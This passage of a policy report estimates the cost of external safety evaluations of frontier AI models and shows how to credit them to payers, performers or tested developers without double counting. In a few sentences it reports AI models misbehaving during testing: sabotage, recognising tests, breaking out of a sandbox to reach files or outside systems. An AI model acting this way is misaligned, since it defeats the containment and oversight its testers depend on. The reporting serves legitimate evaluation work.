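| Muse Spark | Apollo Research | Awareness of being tested, deception, loss of control | Unknown, probably Meta |
| Muse Spark | Irregular | Cybersecurity | Unknown |
| Muse Spark | Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio, Frontier Design | Biosecurity, including advice | Unknown |
| GLM-5 | None arranged before release | None | None |
| GPT-5.6 | UK AISI | Alignment, ease of monitoring | UK taxpayers |
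| GPT-5.6 | Apollo Research | Sandbagging | Unknown, probably OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Actions beyond the assigned task | UK taxpayers |
| Claude Opus 5 | UK AISI | Cybersecurity | UK taxpayers |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | One partner, not named | Not stated | Unknown |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Irregular | Cybersecurity | Unknown |
| OpenAI's models generally (pilot project) | METR | Automated AI research, loss of control | METR's donors |

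The table lists 19 engagements with a named evaluator for the five index models. The payer is clear in only six, of which taxpayers paid for three and Google DeepMind paid for three. In four others, the evidence suggests that the developer paid. For the remaining nine, most of them Meta's, there is too little evidence even to guess.

No donor is confirmed to have paid for testing any of the five models, which is surprising because much of the worry about miscounting concerns donated work. Some of the unknown payers may be donors, but the main reason is that METR didn't evaluate GPT-5.5 directly and isn't named as a tester of the others. Much of METR's recent work with developers, such as its Frontier Risk Report on the AI agents inside four companies, isn't tied to a single release. A table with rows only for models would leave out that work, so the pilot project has its own row.

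### Notes on particular models

Claude Opus 4.7 shows why it's worth checking several documents. In the survey, Anthropic mentioned only UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, but the Future of Life Institute also found alignment tests in the system card. UK AISI has published results from the alignment tests. It had seen some worrying behaviour in another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, such as continuing sabotage, and reports that Opus 4.7 didn't appear to share it.

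Opus 4.7 may also have had more outside testers than its card names. According to a Chinese translation of the card, Anthropic thanks several outside testers near the beginning without identifying them there. The card for the earlier Opus 4.6 has separate sections on testing by UK AISI, Apollo Research and Andon Labs. Counting names would suggest that outside testing of behaviour shrank from three organisations to one. It may have, or Anthropic may have named fewer of its testers.

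For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it can be hard to tell which model a test was about. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) refers readers to the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) for details of the evaluations, but that report is about the previous model. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it considers Gemini 3 Pro its most recent new flagship for the purposes of its safety framework. The institute's evidence on Gemini 3.1 Pro includes outside testing on radicalisation and extremism, but cites both documents for it. The names in the table come from the survey answer, which is explicitly about Gemini 3.1 Pro.

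Muse Spark has the longest list of outside organisations but the least information about payment. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes Apollo's work as independent third-party testing. It also reports that Apollo found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen, meaning that the model often recognised it was being tested. Irregular confirms its own part in *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, where it calls the work a new collaboration with Meta and explains that it used two of its own sets of hacking tests. Neither "independent" nor "collaboration" rules out a fee.

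Some of Meta's eight organisations may not have tested the model. Meta describes the work of Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design as "engagements" on biosecurity, which included modelling threats, designing experiments and interpreting results. Some of these four may have only advised Meta on its own tests, which wouldn't make them evaluators in the sense used here. If Meta gave more detail, this row would probably split into several, and some of the names might drop out.

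The rows for newer models are less complete. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's system card has separate sections on work by UK AISI and Apollo. The row for GPT-6 Astra relies on *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the analyst firm Futurum Group, and UK AISI's own account would be a better source. The source for Claude Opus 5 is Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026).

Incident reports sometimes reveal who tested a model. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) names Irregular as Meta's testing partner for Muse Spark 1.1, because a mistake in Irregular's set-up let the model reach the internet and break into another company's systems. Such reports can help check system cards, but they are unlikely to mention fees.

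A developer may disclose little about who tested its model. Anthropic reports that an outside partner testing Claude Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files it shouldn't have been able to reach, but doesn't name the partner in that passage. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company kept Mythos 5.1 out of UK AISI's pre-release testing, although the institute had tested Mythos 5. So the partner probably wasn't UK AISI, and we can't assume that taxpayers paid.

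## Estimating what the external work cost

Evaluators and developers hardly ever publish the price of a single external evaluation, so adding a cost column to the inventory requires estimates. These usually start from the evaluator's annual budget, since governments publish theirs and some donors announce their grants. A budget pays for much more than testing, so the estimate depends heavily on the share spent on testing named models. The results are rough, but they show whether a test cost thousands of pounds or millions, which is often enough to tell whether it could change a ranking.

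### What the main evaluators spend

UK AISI has the largest and best documented budget. DSIT (2025), the government department that runs the institute, allocated it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. DSIT says this will maintain the institute's current operations, but that its figures are a guide because it may move money between years or away from programmes that underspend.

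The £60 million pays for the institute's own research as well as tests of named models. It may also fund the institute's Alignment Project, but DSIT doesn't say whether it does.

CAISI, the American centre, has far less. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. This is easy to confuse with the $55 million for all AI research and measurement at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body. The $10 million is part of that sum, according to a letter to Congress from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts CAISI's resources for the year at about $15 million because the centre also had a $10 million loan from a government technology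 fund, spread over two years.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million for fiscal 2027. IFP puts the request at $27 million. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million and that one able to do everything the administration has asked of it would cost $84 million.

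The 2027 request would pay for CAISI to lead US testing of commercial AI systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats. It would also pay for CAISI to analyse Chinese models, assess the general state of AI progress and promote the adoption of American AI abroad, none of which involves examining an American developer's model before release.

Figures for METR and Apollo Research are much weaker because they are a blogger's estimates. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated METR's annual budget at $5 million and Apollo's at $15 million in a post of 26 November 2025. The Astral Codex Ten scene wiki quotes the passage on its *Apollo Research* page. METR may spend more now that it runs larger projects, such as its risk report on four developers. Its annual tax return would be a better source, since US charities must file returns that anyone can read. Even an exact budget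 would leave out the free tokens METR gets from developers.

Apollo's known grants are small compared with Alexander's estimate that it spends $15 million a year. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 from June 2023, and the foundation also lists a separate $2,178,700 grant for general support, for a total of about $3.7 million. If Alexander's estimate is right, most of the money must come from elsewhere, presumably including the fees Apollo charges developers. Some of Apollo's spending also goes on its products.

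| Evaluator | Annual budget | Period | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million | 2025/26 | Allocation, DSIT |
| UK AISI | £60 million | Each year, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Plan, DSIT |
| CAISI | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Fiscal 2026 | Appropriation, FedScoop; loan, IFP |
| CAISI | $28 million | Fiscal 2027 | Request to Congress, Gates and Szakal |
| METR | $5 million | Late 2025 | Alexander's estimate |
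| Apollo Research | $15 million | Late 2025 | Alexander's estimate |

### From a budget to one test

A simple formula turns an annual budget into the cost of one engagement:

*Cost of one engagement = annual budget × share spent on testing named models × this engagement's share of that testing + direct costs + model use*

Direct costs are what the evaluator spends on a particular test, for example on specialist contractors or laboratory time. Model use is the cost of the tokens. Each is counted separately only if the budget doesn't already include it. If UK AISI pays for tokens out of its £60 million, the budget already includes them, but tokens that a developer gives away are counted separately.

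Suppose that a quarter of UK AISI's £60 million goes on testing named models, and that the institute carries out 12 engagements of equal size in a year. The testing then costs £15 million and each engagement £1.25 million, before any direct costs and free tokens. If the share is only 10%, each engagement costs £0.5 million. If it is 50%, each costs £2.5 million. The number of engagements matters just as much:

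| Share spent on testing named models | 6 engagements a year | 12 engagements a year | 24 engagements a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1 million each | £0.5 million each | £0.25 million each |
| 25% | £2.5 million each | £1.25 million each | £0.63 million each |
| 50% | £5 million each | £2.5 million each | £1.25 million each |

The lowest and highest results differ by a factor of 20, so a single figure is nearly meaningless without its assumptions. Both assumptions have some basis. The incomplete inventory lists UK AISI as testing five models from 2026, so 12 engagements in a year seems plausible.

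IFP's cost estimate for a fully funded CAISI is a useful guide to the share of spending that goes to testing named models. Of the $84 million total, $52 million falls under four headings, and the rest covers support staff, overheads, contractors and computing. Running evaluations and monitoring the field takes $13.7 million, or about 26% of the $52 million. Some of that is monitoring, such as studying how other countries use AI, so the share for testing alone would be a little lower.

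Another $24.6 million of IFP's costing is for developing evaluations and standards. Including this work raises the share from 26% to nearly three-quarters. IFP expects that evaluators can use a test for many years once they have built it. Testing the tenth model therefore costs much less than testing the first, and charging the whole cost of building the test to the first model would be unfair. A sensible compromise is to publish one figure for the cost of running the test and another that adds part of the cost of building it.

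Real engagements also differ in size. If one large test took up 20% of the year's £15 million, it would cost £3 million, while a small one at 3% would cost £450,000. Staff days are probably the best basis for estimating these shares, since most of an evaluator's spending is on people. Page counts in system cards are a poor substitute because the developer decides how much to write about each tester.

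Staff costs provide a check on the £1.25 million estimate. IFP estimates that one technical employee at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year, of which $195,200 is salary and the rest is overheads. At an assumed exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound, £1.25 million is about $1.66 million, which would pay for a little under five such employees for a year. A test that occupied ten people for three weeks would take 0.6 of a staff-year and cost about $200,000. The £1.25 million estimate is therefore too high for a short test, unless it includes building the test and analysing the results.

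Some external work is much cheaper still. The two researchers from METR and Redwood Research who attacked OpenAI's monitoring system for three weeks put in six staff-weeks, which would cost about $40,000 at IFP's rate. That rate is for government staff, so the real cost may have been higher. A ranking that counted every engagement equally would give this job the same value as a £3 million test.

### Spent, charged or replicated

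Even with perfect accounts, a single test could defensibly be valued at what the evaluator spent, what it charged the developer, or what the developer would have had to pay to do the work itself.

The formula estimates the evaluator's spending, which suits a comparison of total resources. The amount the evaluator charges the developer suits a comparison of developers' own spending, and it is zero for a free test. Suppose an evaluator spends $1 million on a test, charges the developer $400,000 and covers the rest from donations. The developer's own spending is $400,000. Total resources are $1 million, not $1.4 million, because the fee paid for part of the same work. The charge is often the hardest of the three figures to find.

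The replication cost helps in judging how much a developer saved when somebody else did the work. The best-known estimate is in Scott Alexander's post, which argues that safety tests would cost little compared with training a model. Alexander put METR's and Apollo's combined budgets at $20 million. Reasoning that nonprofits can pay lower salaries than big companies, he suggested, "for the sake of argument", that OpenAI might need $25 million to replicate their work. He expected GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most a thousandth to that cost.

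The $25 million is an order-of-magnitude estimate. It is too high in that it starts from the evaluators' entire budgets, since OpenAI would not need to replicate METR's fundraising or most of its research. But the allowance for salaries looks too small. Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that Anthropic's staff now cost it more than $100,000 per person per month. That is at least $1.2 million a year, more than three times IFP's figure for a government expert. Alexander's figures allow for a difference of only 25%.

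In the UK AISI example, five staff-years would cost about $1.75 million at IFP's rate and $6 million at Anthropic's. The real gap is probably smaller, because Hale's figure presumably includes share awards, whose value moves with the company's, and because a developer's engineers already know the model and have systems for testing it. But Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. I therefore expect that replicating the work would cost a developer more than the evaluator spent, perhaps two or three times as much.

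Alexander also asked people who work at AI companies whether his estimate seemed right. They suggested a total ten times higher, about 1% of the cost of training, because most of the burden would be complexity, staff and delay. That may be a fair estimate of what testing costs a company overall. But a developer that holds back a release for outside testing bears the delay even if the test is free, so counting delay as part of the value of a donated test would credit the donor with a burden that fell on the developer.

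The cost of replicating an external evaluation in-house is also the wrong figure for comparing how much independent scrutiny developers receive. A developer can hire biologists and run the same questions, but its own evaluation wouldn't be independent.

### What free model use is worth

Developers often contribute API credits, which can be valued at the list price an ordinary customer would pay or at the developer's own cost of running the model.

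*Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that customers with early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos paid $25 per million input tokens (the text the model reads) and $125 per million output tokens (the text it writes). Suppose an evaluator uses 4 billion input tokens and 800 million output tokens during several weeks of tests. The input and output tokens would each cost $100,000, so the credits would be worth $200,000 at list price.

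To get from there to Anthropic's own cost, we need its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. The investment-research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated this at about 44% for the second quarter of 2026. Direct costs would then be about 56% of revenue, so the credits would have cost Anthropic roughly $112,000.

The $112,000 estimate is based on average costs. Large customers get discounts, so Anthropic's costs are probably a smaller share of the list price than of the price people actually pay. But serving one more user can cost more than the average. In the third quarter, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term contracts, which it says cost significantly more than its long-term supply. The estimate could be too low if free tokens took up capacity that Anthropic then had to replace at those prices, and it would be far too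 high if they ran on chips that would otherwise have been idle.

I think the developer's cost is the better choice when comparing companies' own spending, because it is closer to what each company gave up. Using list price would rank a company higher for charging more. Buntz reports that Mythos cost five times as much as Anthropic's Opus model, so the same number of Opus tokens would have been worth only $40,000 at list price. List price is more useful for estimating what the credits saved the evaluator, but it tends to overstate the savings, since an evaluator that had to pay would probably use fewer tokens.

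The choice matters most when companies announce large programmes. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use Mythos for security work. Glasswing isn't a programme of external evaluations, but it shows how large credit commitments can be. At list price, the commitment exceeds UK AISI's annual budget of about $80 million. At 56% of list price, it is $56 million, and Anthropic may end up giving less. The amount of credit that evaluators used is a better figure to record than the amount a company offered, which can be far higher.

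### The cost of hosting testers

Testing also takes up the time of the developer's engineers, lawyers and safety staff. None of this appears on an invoice, so comparisons are likely to miss it.

The estimate is the number of staff-months multiplied by the cost of a staff-month, plus equipment and office space. At Hale's rate, an engineer who spends a week helping a remote evaluator costs Anthropic about $25,000. Evaluators who work inside the company need much more support. If two employees each gave half their time to a visiting team for three months, the three staff-months would cost about $300,000.

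The cost of hosting external evaluators is likely to grow. Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If five organisations each needed three staff-months of help, hosting them would cost about $1.5 million.

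We can now put the pieces together for an imaginary UK AISI engagement with Anthropic, using the assumptions above.

| Part of the cost | Who bears it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Share of UK AISI's budget | UK taxpayers | $1.66 million |
| Free tokens, at the developer's cost | Anthropic | $0.11 million |
| Hosting, three staff-months | Anthropic | $0.30 million |
| Total | | $2.07 million |

Anthropic bears about a fifth of the $2.07 million total, or $0.41 million. Recording the full amount as its own spending would overstate its contribution about fivefold, and recording nothing would omit that contribution. Anthropic's share is sensitive to the hosting estimate, and would fall to about $0.14 million if the test were run remotely with one week of an engineer's help.

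### How much the total could matter

Many of these numbers are uncertain. One way to check whether they could change a comparison is to add up the main evaluators' entire budgets, as if they only tested one developer's models. UK AISI's £60 million is about $80 million. Adding $15 million for CAISI, $15 million for Apollo and $5 million for METR gives $115 million a year.

For comparison, we need a developer's spending on research and development. Anthropic is the best candidate because it has published accounts in order to sell shares. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is preliminary, and Anthropic warns on the cover that the information may change. The accounts run to the end of June. For the first half of 2026, Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating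 loss of $693 million, which implies operating costs of about $17.0 billion.

Research and development made up $9.74 billion of this, according to a chart in *Research & Development World*, the trade magazine that Buntz writes for. Doubling that figure gives about $19.5 billion for a year. The four evaluators' combined budgets are 0.6% of that, or about two days of Anthropic's research and development spending.

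The gap has probably widened since. Anthropic's operating costs rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third, according to the amended prospectus it filed on 2 November (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends as much in 15 hours as all four evaluators do in a year.

The $115 million is far more than any one developer could have received, because the evaluators test several companies' models and also do other work. If a quarter of the money went to testing named models, and a third of that went to one developer's models, that developer's share would be about $10 million, or 0.05% of Anthropic's research and development. The $115 million isn't a strict upper limit on all external work, because it leaves out SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, several other evaluators and all free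 tokens, and its figures for METR and Apollo are guesses from 2025. But even if the true total were three times as large, it would be less than 2% of Anthropic's research and development.

Comparing external work with the developer's spending on safety would be more useful, but that spending is harder to find. Nolan gives only total operating expenses, and the $9.74 billion covers all research and development. The prospectus may still have a separate figure for safety, so anyone relying on this comparison should check the notes to the accounts. American accounting rules require companies to disclose their total research and development costs, but they don't define safety research as a category. A company that published a figure would therefore be using its own definition, which might differ from a rival's.

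The nearest substitute is Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research computing during one week in July. If safety also took 6% of all research and development spending, it would come to about $1.2 billion a year. The evaluators' combined budgets would then be about 10% of Anthropic's safety spending, compared with 0.6% of its total research and development spending. But IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that the percentage doesn't directly reflect its total effort on safety, because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training frontier models. Safety's share of salaries could easily be higher.

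External evaluations look tiny beside research as a whole mainly because evaluation mostly uses experts' time, while research budgets go largely to computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In its costing of CAISI, IFP sets computing at only 8% of what the centre would spend on staff and overheads. The cost of a few dozen experts will always be a very small percentage of a budget that consists largely of chips, however important the experts' work is.

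The result changes if the external work is compared with similar work inside the company. Suppose a developer has 30 staff who test its models for dangerous abilities, at $1.2 million each, or $36 million a year. Four free engagements from UK AISI at $1.66 million each would add $6.6 million, about 18% of the team's budget. At IFP's rate, the same $6.6 million would pay for about 19 staff-years, nearly two-thirds as many as the developer's own team provides in a year. A smaller developer with ten testers would get almost twice as much labour from the same engagements as from its own staff.

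## Assigning each evaluation once

Once an evaluation has an estimated cost, the compiler of the comparison has to decide whose total to add it to. The payer, the performer and the tested company can be three different organisations, and crediting any one of them is defensible. The totals go wrong when the compiler counts the same evaluation twice, or credits one developer for the evaluations it paid for and its rival for the evaluations it underwent.

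### Three crediting rules

Crediting the payer assigns each evaluation's cost to whoever bore it, so a test that OpenAI buys counts for OpenAI, and a test that METR's donors fund counts for the donors. This rule produces the own-spending measure. It is useful to an investor asking about a developer's budget, but it misleads people who take the result as a sign that outsiders know the models well. It is also the hardest rule to apply, because it requires knowing the fees.

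Crediting the performer assigns the cost to the organisation whose staff did the work. A test that Apollo Research runs counts for Apollo even if the developer paid for all of it. A government might use this rule to find out who has the skills to test models, and whether enough of those people work outside the developers. But a developer that hires outsiders will look less active than one that does the same work itself. If a developer moved its testing team into a separate firm and kept paying the team's full cost, its total would fall even though the spending and the work stayed the same.

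One option is to assign each evaluation's cost to the developer whose model was tested, no matter who paid or did the work. This gives the total-resources measure, which funders can use to see where little testing is done. People who read it as a measure of effort would wrongly credit DeepSeek for METR's uninvited test. Some work, such as METR's research on time horizons, has no single tested company, so a table using this rule needs an extra row for general work.

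### An example with three developers

This example uses three imaginary developers, A, B and C, whose finances differ from those of the earlier pair. Figures are in millions of dollars a year. In this example, fees exactly cover the evaluators' costs, so a dollar of fees represents a dollar of work.

| Developer | In-house work | Fees paid to evaluators | Donated evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 5 |
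| B | 35 | 2 | 25 |
| C | 48 | 0 | 0 |

The three rules give these totals:

| Rule | A | B | C | Others | Total | Order of developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the performer | 40 | 35 | 48 | 42 (evaluators) | 165 | C, A, B |
| Credit the payer | 50 | 37 | 48 | 30 (donors) | 165 | A, C, B |
| Credit the tested company | 55 | 62 | 48 | 0 | 165 | B, A, C |

Each rule puts a different developer first. C could truthfully advertise that its staff do more safety work than its rivals' staff, A could say that it spends the most, and B could say that its models receive the most work overall. B ranks last under the other two rules and comes first under this one only because of the 25 that donors gave.

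All three rules give the same total, 165, as long as the table includes the evaluators and donors. If a compiler's total changes with the rule, some work has been left out or counted twice.

The most likely way to fail the check is to credit the tested companies with the evaluations, which already accounts for all 165, and then add a separate row for the evaluators. The evaluators' accounts show 42 of spending, 12 from fees and 30 from donations, and adding it gives 207, about a quarter too much. The mistake is easy to make because the 42 comes from different documents, such as a nonprofit's tax return or a government budget, and so looks like additional spending.

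Using different rules for different companies does as much damage and is harder to spot in the total. Suppose a compiler takes A's figure (50) from its accounts and B's (62) from a press release listing all the testing its models went through. B then leads by 12. If the compiler had credited the payer in both cases, B's figure would have been 37, and B would have trailed by 13.

### Dividing by the research budget

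A large company will probably spend more on safety than a small one, so many people would rather compare the share of its budget that each company spends on safety. Suppose A spends 1,000 on research, B 500 and C 1,200.

| Numerator | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house work | 4.0% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| What the developer pays | 5.0% | 7.4% | 4.0% |
| All work received | 5.5% | 12.4% | 4.0% |

B now comes first in every row, including the two where it came last in dollars, because it puts a larger share of its research budget into safety than the others do. C loses its lead on in-house work and ties with A, since its extra 8 comes out of a larger budget.

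The last row is misleading. B's share rises from 7.4% to 12.4% because the numerator includes 25 that never passed through B's accounts. The denominator still contains only B's money, so the result is no longer a share of B's spending. The size of the boost also depends on the developer's budget. The same 25 of donated work adds 5 points to B's ratio but would add only 2.5 to A's and about 2.1 to C's.

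B leads in this example either way, but donated work can also change the order. If B's research budget were 800, its own safety spending would be 4.6% of that budget, below A's 5.0%. Including donated work would raise B to 7.8% and A to 5.5%, putting B ahead. A start-up with a research budget of 20 that received a free evaluation worth 25 would appear to devote 125% of its budget to safety, even though it had spent nothing on safety itself.

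To fix this, the numerator should include only money that is also in the denominator. A compiler should check this for fees too, since a company may record an evaluator's invoice under legal or compliance costs. Donated work can have a separate ratio. For each dollar of in-house work, B's models receive 77 cents of outside work, A's about 38 cents, and C's none.

### How official statistics count research once

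Governments face the same problem when they measure research spending. A ministry may give money to a university, which pays a company to do part of the work, and all three may report the same spending. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the rules that national statistical offices use to deal with this, currently in the *Frascati Manual 2015*.

It separates where the work happens from where the money comes from. *Intramural* research is what an organisation does itself, and *extramural* research is what it pays others to do. *Internal funds* come from within the organisation's control, and *external funds* come from outside it. A's in-house 40 is intramural work with internal funds. The 10 that A pays to evaluators is extramural research for A, but intramural work with external funds for the evaluators. An organisation can report both kinds of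 research, but the OECD warns against adding them together for a whole sector or country, because one organisation's extramural research is another's intramural research.

A country's headline figure, gross domestic expenditure on R&D, adds up only what performers spent on their own work. Each performer also reports who funded it. The OECD strongly recommends collecting the data this way because the performer knows how much of the money really went on research, and in which year. Statisticians usually present the result as a grid of funders against performers. For the three imaginary developers it looks like this:

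| Payer | Work done by A | Work done by B | Work done by C | Work done by evaluators | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 0 | 35 | 0 | 2 | 37 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Donors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Total done | 40 | 35 | 48 | 42 | 165 |

The right-hand column totals spending by payer, the bottom row totals it by performer, and each dollar is entered in exactly one cell. An inventory of evaluations can work the same way, with one row and one cost for each engagement and separate columns for the payer, the performer and the tested company. Readers can then total the costs by whichever column suits their question.

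Countries can also publish gross national expenditure on R&D, which covers research that a country's own institutions finance, at home or abroad, but not foreign-funded research done in the country. This figure corresponds to a developer's own spending, while the domestic figure corresponds to in-house work. The OECD doesn't ask statisticians to decide which figure is correct.

Totals from funders and performers rarely match. A funder reports the price it paid, which may include the performer's profit, while the performer reports its costs. Contracts run over several years, and the two sides may record the money in different years. They may also disagree about what counts as research. In the defence industry, governments sometimes report more research funding to contractors than the contractors record as research. The OECD recommends publishing the gap along with any known reasons for it,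 and adds that a gap doesn't necessarily mean anyone measured badly. The same sort of gap would appear if a developer booked a contract as safety testing and the evaluator booked it as consultancy.

### How the same work gets in twice

The most obvious duplicate is a fee that both the developer and the evaluator report. Google DeepMind pays Apollo for testing, so the same money could appear in Google DeepMind's safety spending and in Apollo's account of its evaluation work. The two entries can be hard to match. If a developer pays $1 million in December for a test that the evaluator carries out the following spring at a cost of $800,000, the amounts and years both differ, and a compiler could easily take them for two tests.

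An evaluator may deliberately charge more than its work costs. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks, has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants to avoid subsidising its partners, and it puts any profit back into its mission, mainly its public research. Part of a developer's fee may therefore pay for a different piece of work later. The safest approach is to take all the figures from one side, preferably the evaluators', and use the other side's only as a check.

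Subcontracting can lead to more double counting. If a developer pays an evaluator $3 million and the evaluator passes $1 million on to a laboratory, they could report $3 million, $3 million and $1 million respectively, a total of $7 million for $3 million of work. Under the OECD's rules, the evaluator leaves out what it passes on, so it reports $2 million and the laboratory reports $1 million.

The OECD makes an exception when the subcontractor only supplies an input. In its example, a drug company hires a research firm to run a clinical trial, and the firm pays hospitals to recruit and test patients. The firm reports the whole cost and the hospitals report nothing, because the firm determines whether the drug is effective. An evaluator that pays virologists to take a test so it can compare their scores with a model's is in the same position as the research firm. But if an evaluator commissions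 another group to run a separate study, that group should report the study.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Panoplia Laboratories ran the laboratory trial of novices that involved Gemini 2.5 Pro, with some funding from the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum gets at least part of its money from its member companies. A compiler who added up Panoplia's costs, the Forum's contribution and the members' payments to the Forum would count some dollars three times.

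### One test, several developers

Evaluators often build a test once and use it on many models. For example, Apollo has tested models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and presumably reused much of its material. Suppose an evaluator spends 12 units on a set of tests and runs them on models from three developers. Crediting each developer with the full 12 units would bring the total to 36, although the evaluator spent only 12.

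Crediting each company with 12 is acceptable if the aim is only to describe the testing each model underwent, because each underwent a test that cost 12. But these figures can't be added together. To get a total, the compiler has to divide the cost, most simply into equal shares of 4.

Under an equal split, each company's credit falls when another company joins. Suppose that 9 of the 12 went on building the tests and that each run costs 1. If the evaluator then tests a fourth developer's model, the total rises to 13 and each share drops from 4 to 3.25, even though nothing about the original three developers' testing has changed. It seems better to credit each company with the 1 that its own run cost and to leave the 9 in the row for general work. That row could become very large, though, since building tests is often the expensive part.

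METR's Frontier Risk Report is shared work of this kind, with four participating companies. METR could say how much staff time it spent on each, but much of the work, such as designing the assessment, was common to all four. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is used more widely. OpenAI mentions it among the outside tests for GPT-5, and the Future of Life Institute's index uses scores from the subset of its questions that experts think a model should refuse to answer. Crediting every company whose model has been tested on it with the cost of writing the questions would count SecureBio's work many times.

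One developer sometimes pays to build a test that is later used on its rivals' models. Epoch AI developed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in an engagement with OpenAI, and in 2026 it ran a FrontierMath evaluation for Google DeepMind. A foundation, Coefficient Giving, also gave Epoch $70,000 to improve the benchmark. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, so it probably doesn't belong in a safety total, but a safety test could be funded and used in the same way. The cost of building that test would then be split between the developer and the foundation in proportion to what each paid, and the rival would get credit only for the evaluation it paid for.

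### Grants between evaluators

UK AISI both evaluates and funds other people's work. It describes its research as a combination of in-house work and more than £15 million in grants. METR is one of the organisations it supports. Adding UK AISI's budget to METR's therefore counts that support twice, assuming it comes out of UK AISI's budget.

The error from double counting is probably small at present, since METR accounts for about $5 million of the four main evaluators' combined $115 million. Even if UK AISI paid for all of METR's work, the duplicate would be about 4% of the total. Double counting would matter more in a list of nonprofits funded mainly by government grants.

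A compiler who credits whoever did the work should count the grant under METR and subtract it from UK AISI's total. One who credits whoever paid should count it as British taxpayers' money and subtract it from the share of METR's work that other donors funded. METR's small contract with the European AI Office needs the same treatment, and it doesn't belong in any developer's total.

METR also pays for outside work. Epoch AI lists METR as a client for which it built a software engineering benchmark in 2025. METR's spending for that year presumably includes what it paid Epoch, and Epoch's spending includes the cost of building the benchmark.

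### Company money in shared funds

Developers also pay into funds that others run. The largest example is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with more than £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

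A careless compiler could record the same money in three places. OpenAI can report its £5.6 million contribution, UK AISI its £27 million fund, and the grant recipients their £27 million in spending, which adds up to nearly £60 million for £27 million of research. Exchange rates can also hide duplicates. The AI Safety Index lists OpenAI's contribution as $7.5 million, which is almost exactly £5.6 million at $1.33 to the pound, so the two figures almost certainly describe one payment.

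Government-run funds can also include private money, which makes it easy to credit the wrong payer. OpenAI alone supplied about 21% of this one. UK AISI's figure of more than £15 million in grants matches the fund's size at launch, so it may include money from companies and charities. The announcement doesn't give amounts for the other partners, and the split would be hard to work out from outside. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists 16 funders and explains that researchers can receive cloud computing and API credits as well as money.

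The OECD lets statisticians treat a grant-maker that pools money from several funders as the source of its grants, but prefers that they trace the money to the original funders. Tracing a £1 million grant from the Alignment Project this way attributes about £210,000 to OpenAI. This split is a convention, because nobody can match one funder's money to a particular researcher. The whole fund supports alignment research rather than tests of named models, so the money belongs in a comparison of safety spending, not one of external evaluations.

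The AI Safety Fund raises the same problem in a case closer to testing. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 with several philanthropists, and it has had more than $10 million to give away. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients, which together received more than $5 million. Apollo, SecureBio, FAR.AI and Faculty AI are among them, and all four have also worked with individual developers on those developers' models. SecureBio's grant was for testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

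If SecureBio later used those tests on an OpenAI model, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft would be among the payers. A compiler might record the work as donated if they knew only that SecureBio is a nonprofit with a research grant, or credit all of it to OpenAI if they knew only that OpenAI gave money to the fund.

### Borrowed tests and borrowed staff
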